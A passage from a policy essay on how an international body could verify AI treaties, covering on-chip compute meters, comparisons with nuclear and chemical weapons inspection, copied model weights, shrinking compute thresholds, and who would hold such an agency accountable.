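The paper cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started when the paper came out in April 2026, the meters would be in wide enough use between late 2031 and 2034. Cloud records and power measurements already work, and they are adequate for a country regulating its own companies if those companies are fairly cooperative. But a treaty between rival countries needs the meters, and the countries that control chip production now are unlikely to control it for ever.

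The paper recommends holding the meters to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave evidence, even if it can't be prevented. A metal seal on a container of uranium won't stop a determined thief, but inspectors who find it broken know to investigate. Governments could begin funding this work before they agree on a treaty. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster development of verification tools for parties that distrust each other, although they are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides. Their recommendation seems right, since negotiators cannot promise inspections that nobody knows how to carry out.

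### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear comparison works best for chips. Frontier training needs scarce, expensive equipment, just as a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. AI hardware is also bulky. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon, while the servers that hold 32,000 H100s weigh more than 500 tonnes.

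Inspectors can tell less about the purpose of AI chips than about the purpose of uranium. They can measure how enriched uranium is, and fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically need about 90%. No similar measurement shows what a cluster of chips is used for, because the same chips can train a translation program one month and a hacking agent the next. The difference may lie in data and code that a company regards as its most valuable secrets.

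Bayer (2025) considers the comparison with the IAEA only partly valid because AI development is decentralised and moves fast. Regroup Playbook prefers aviation as a model. Governments tightly controlled nuclear technology from the start, but AI is already part of daily life, as flying is, and aviation's international rules have lasted from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. Aviation is a good model for making products reliable and sharing incident reports, but a poor one for finding secret training runs, since aviation inspectors rarely have to search for aircraft that a government is hiding.

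The motives also differ. A country that builds a bomb in secret gets a weapon it controls. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that nobody has an interest in building superhuman machines that go rogue, so in principle an AI treaty should be easier to keep. That holds only if governments believe the machines are likely to go rogue. A government that puts the danger at 1% and expects a decisive military advantage might well take the risk.

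### Copies and cheaper training

Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied, so they can be in many places at once. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on a small portable drive. An inspectorate would therefore have to act before a model is released, when outsiders know least about it.

According to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, China's best models are only months behind the American ones, and most are open-weight. A treaty that left China out would gain a year at most. The article also argues that if regulators held back several generations of models and then lifted the ban, society would face all the changes at once, and the few people with earlier access would have had great power in the meantime. A permanent ban would avoid the sudden release, but it would still concentrate power unless it also stopped training.

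More efficient training would also gradually weaken a treaty's limit on compute. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today will need about 3,600 in two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that officials lower the limit whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than earlier ones. This would keep the limit tied to ability, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters into the system. After enough reductions, inspectors would be looking for clusters that use about as much electricity as a supermarket. An inspectorate for compute would therefore probably give governments some extra years, which they would have to use to prepare for models it could no longer detect.

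### Whether Washington and Beijing would let inspectors in

The great powers have shown little enthusiasm for such a body so far. When the General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States was one of two that voted against. If the US government objects to a panel that only writes reports, it is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors at OpenAI. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) says that Beijing has its own strategic reasons to resist rules written elsewhere. It argues that this mistrust strengthens the case for standards that outsiders can verify. Verification is more valuable when countries distrust each other, but agreement is also harder to reach.

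Nuclear history suggests that universal inspection of AI would be hard to achieve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and international inspectors see only the civilian facilities those countries choose to offer. An AI treaty on the same lines would legally exempt the most powerful systems, which is what supporters of public oversight most want to avoid. Countries can also leave agreed inspection rights unused. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has let members demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member country, but none has.

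Rivals have been more willing to inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons allowed 18 inspections a year, but the visits stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Each side accepted inspectors while it gained something from seeing the other's weapons. Under a first AI agreement, Washington and Beijing might likewise each declare a few data centres and let inspectors count chips and seals there without reading any code.

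Such a deal would depend on bargaining power. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks tighter chip controls would strengthen the United States' position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. Fist and colleagues likewise see a larger lead as leverage. They may be right, but a country that is pulling ahead has less reason to accept limits, and China may read the same controls as proof that the United States wants to win.

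*Treaty-Following AI* seeks an alternative to intrusive monitoring. Countries would build their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would break a treaty. For example, if a general ordered an agent to attack a protected target, the agent would refuse. This could reduce accidental breaches, but each country would still have to verify that the other had built its agents this way, which would again require inspection.

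People disagree about whether to wait for the great powers. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. IPS Journal lends this some support, since governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shock of the 1970s. But a body designed in a panic may be a bad one, and an AI crisis might leave little time to build anything. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* wants countries such as Britain, India and Singapore to start an institution now and let the United States and China join later. The founding countries could develop inspection methods and train staff, but they could not inspect the laboratories that matter most. A great power can also leave after joining. Trump withdrew the United States from a global deal on minimum corporate tax as soon as he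 returned to office.

### Who would oversee the agency

Even an international agency that inspected AI perfectly might not provide public oversight, because public oversight has to answer to the public. Such an agency answers to governments, many of them unelected. Citizens cannot vote out its director and usually cannot sue it. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. When victims sued in New York, American courts ruled that the UN was immune.

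Powerful members can also pressure an agency into doing what they want. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and a majority of the members that voted chose to dismiss him. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then someone else had the job. An AI inspector would have reason to fear similar treatment for reporting a violation by the country that paid most of the agency's budget.

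The danger is greatest for a joint laboratory with a monopoly. It would build the world's most powerful systems and, in some versions, help decide that nobody else may build them. Pettit's objection to unchecked power applies to an international organisation as much as to a company, and this one would have no competitor and no regulator above it. Its inspectors would therefore need to belong to a separate organisation.

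An inspectorate is easier to control because its powers can be narrow. Its founding treaty could limit it to counting chips and checking declared runs, and forbid it from collecting trade secrets or judging models' outputs. Companies and individuals could challenge its decisions before an independent tribunal. It could publish its findings by default, so that journalists and parliaments could read them, not only diplomats. National authorities would still do most of the oversight, including all oversight of chatbots and of AI used in hiring and benefits. Voters could hold their governments responsible for how their delegates voted.
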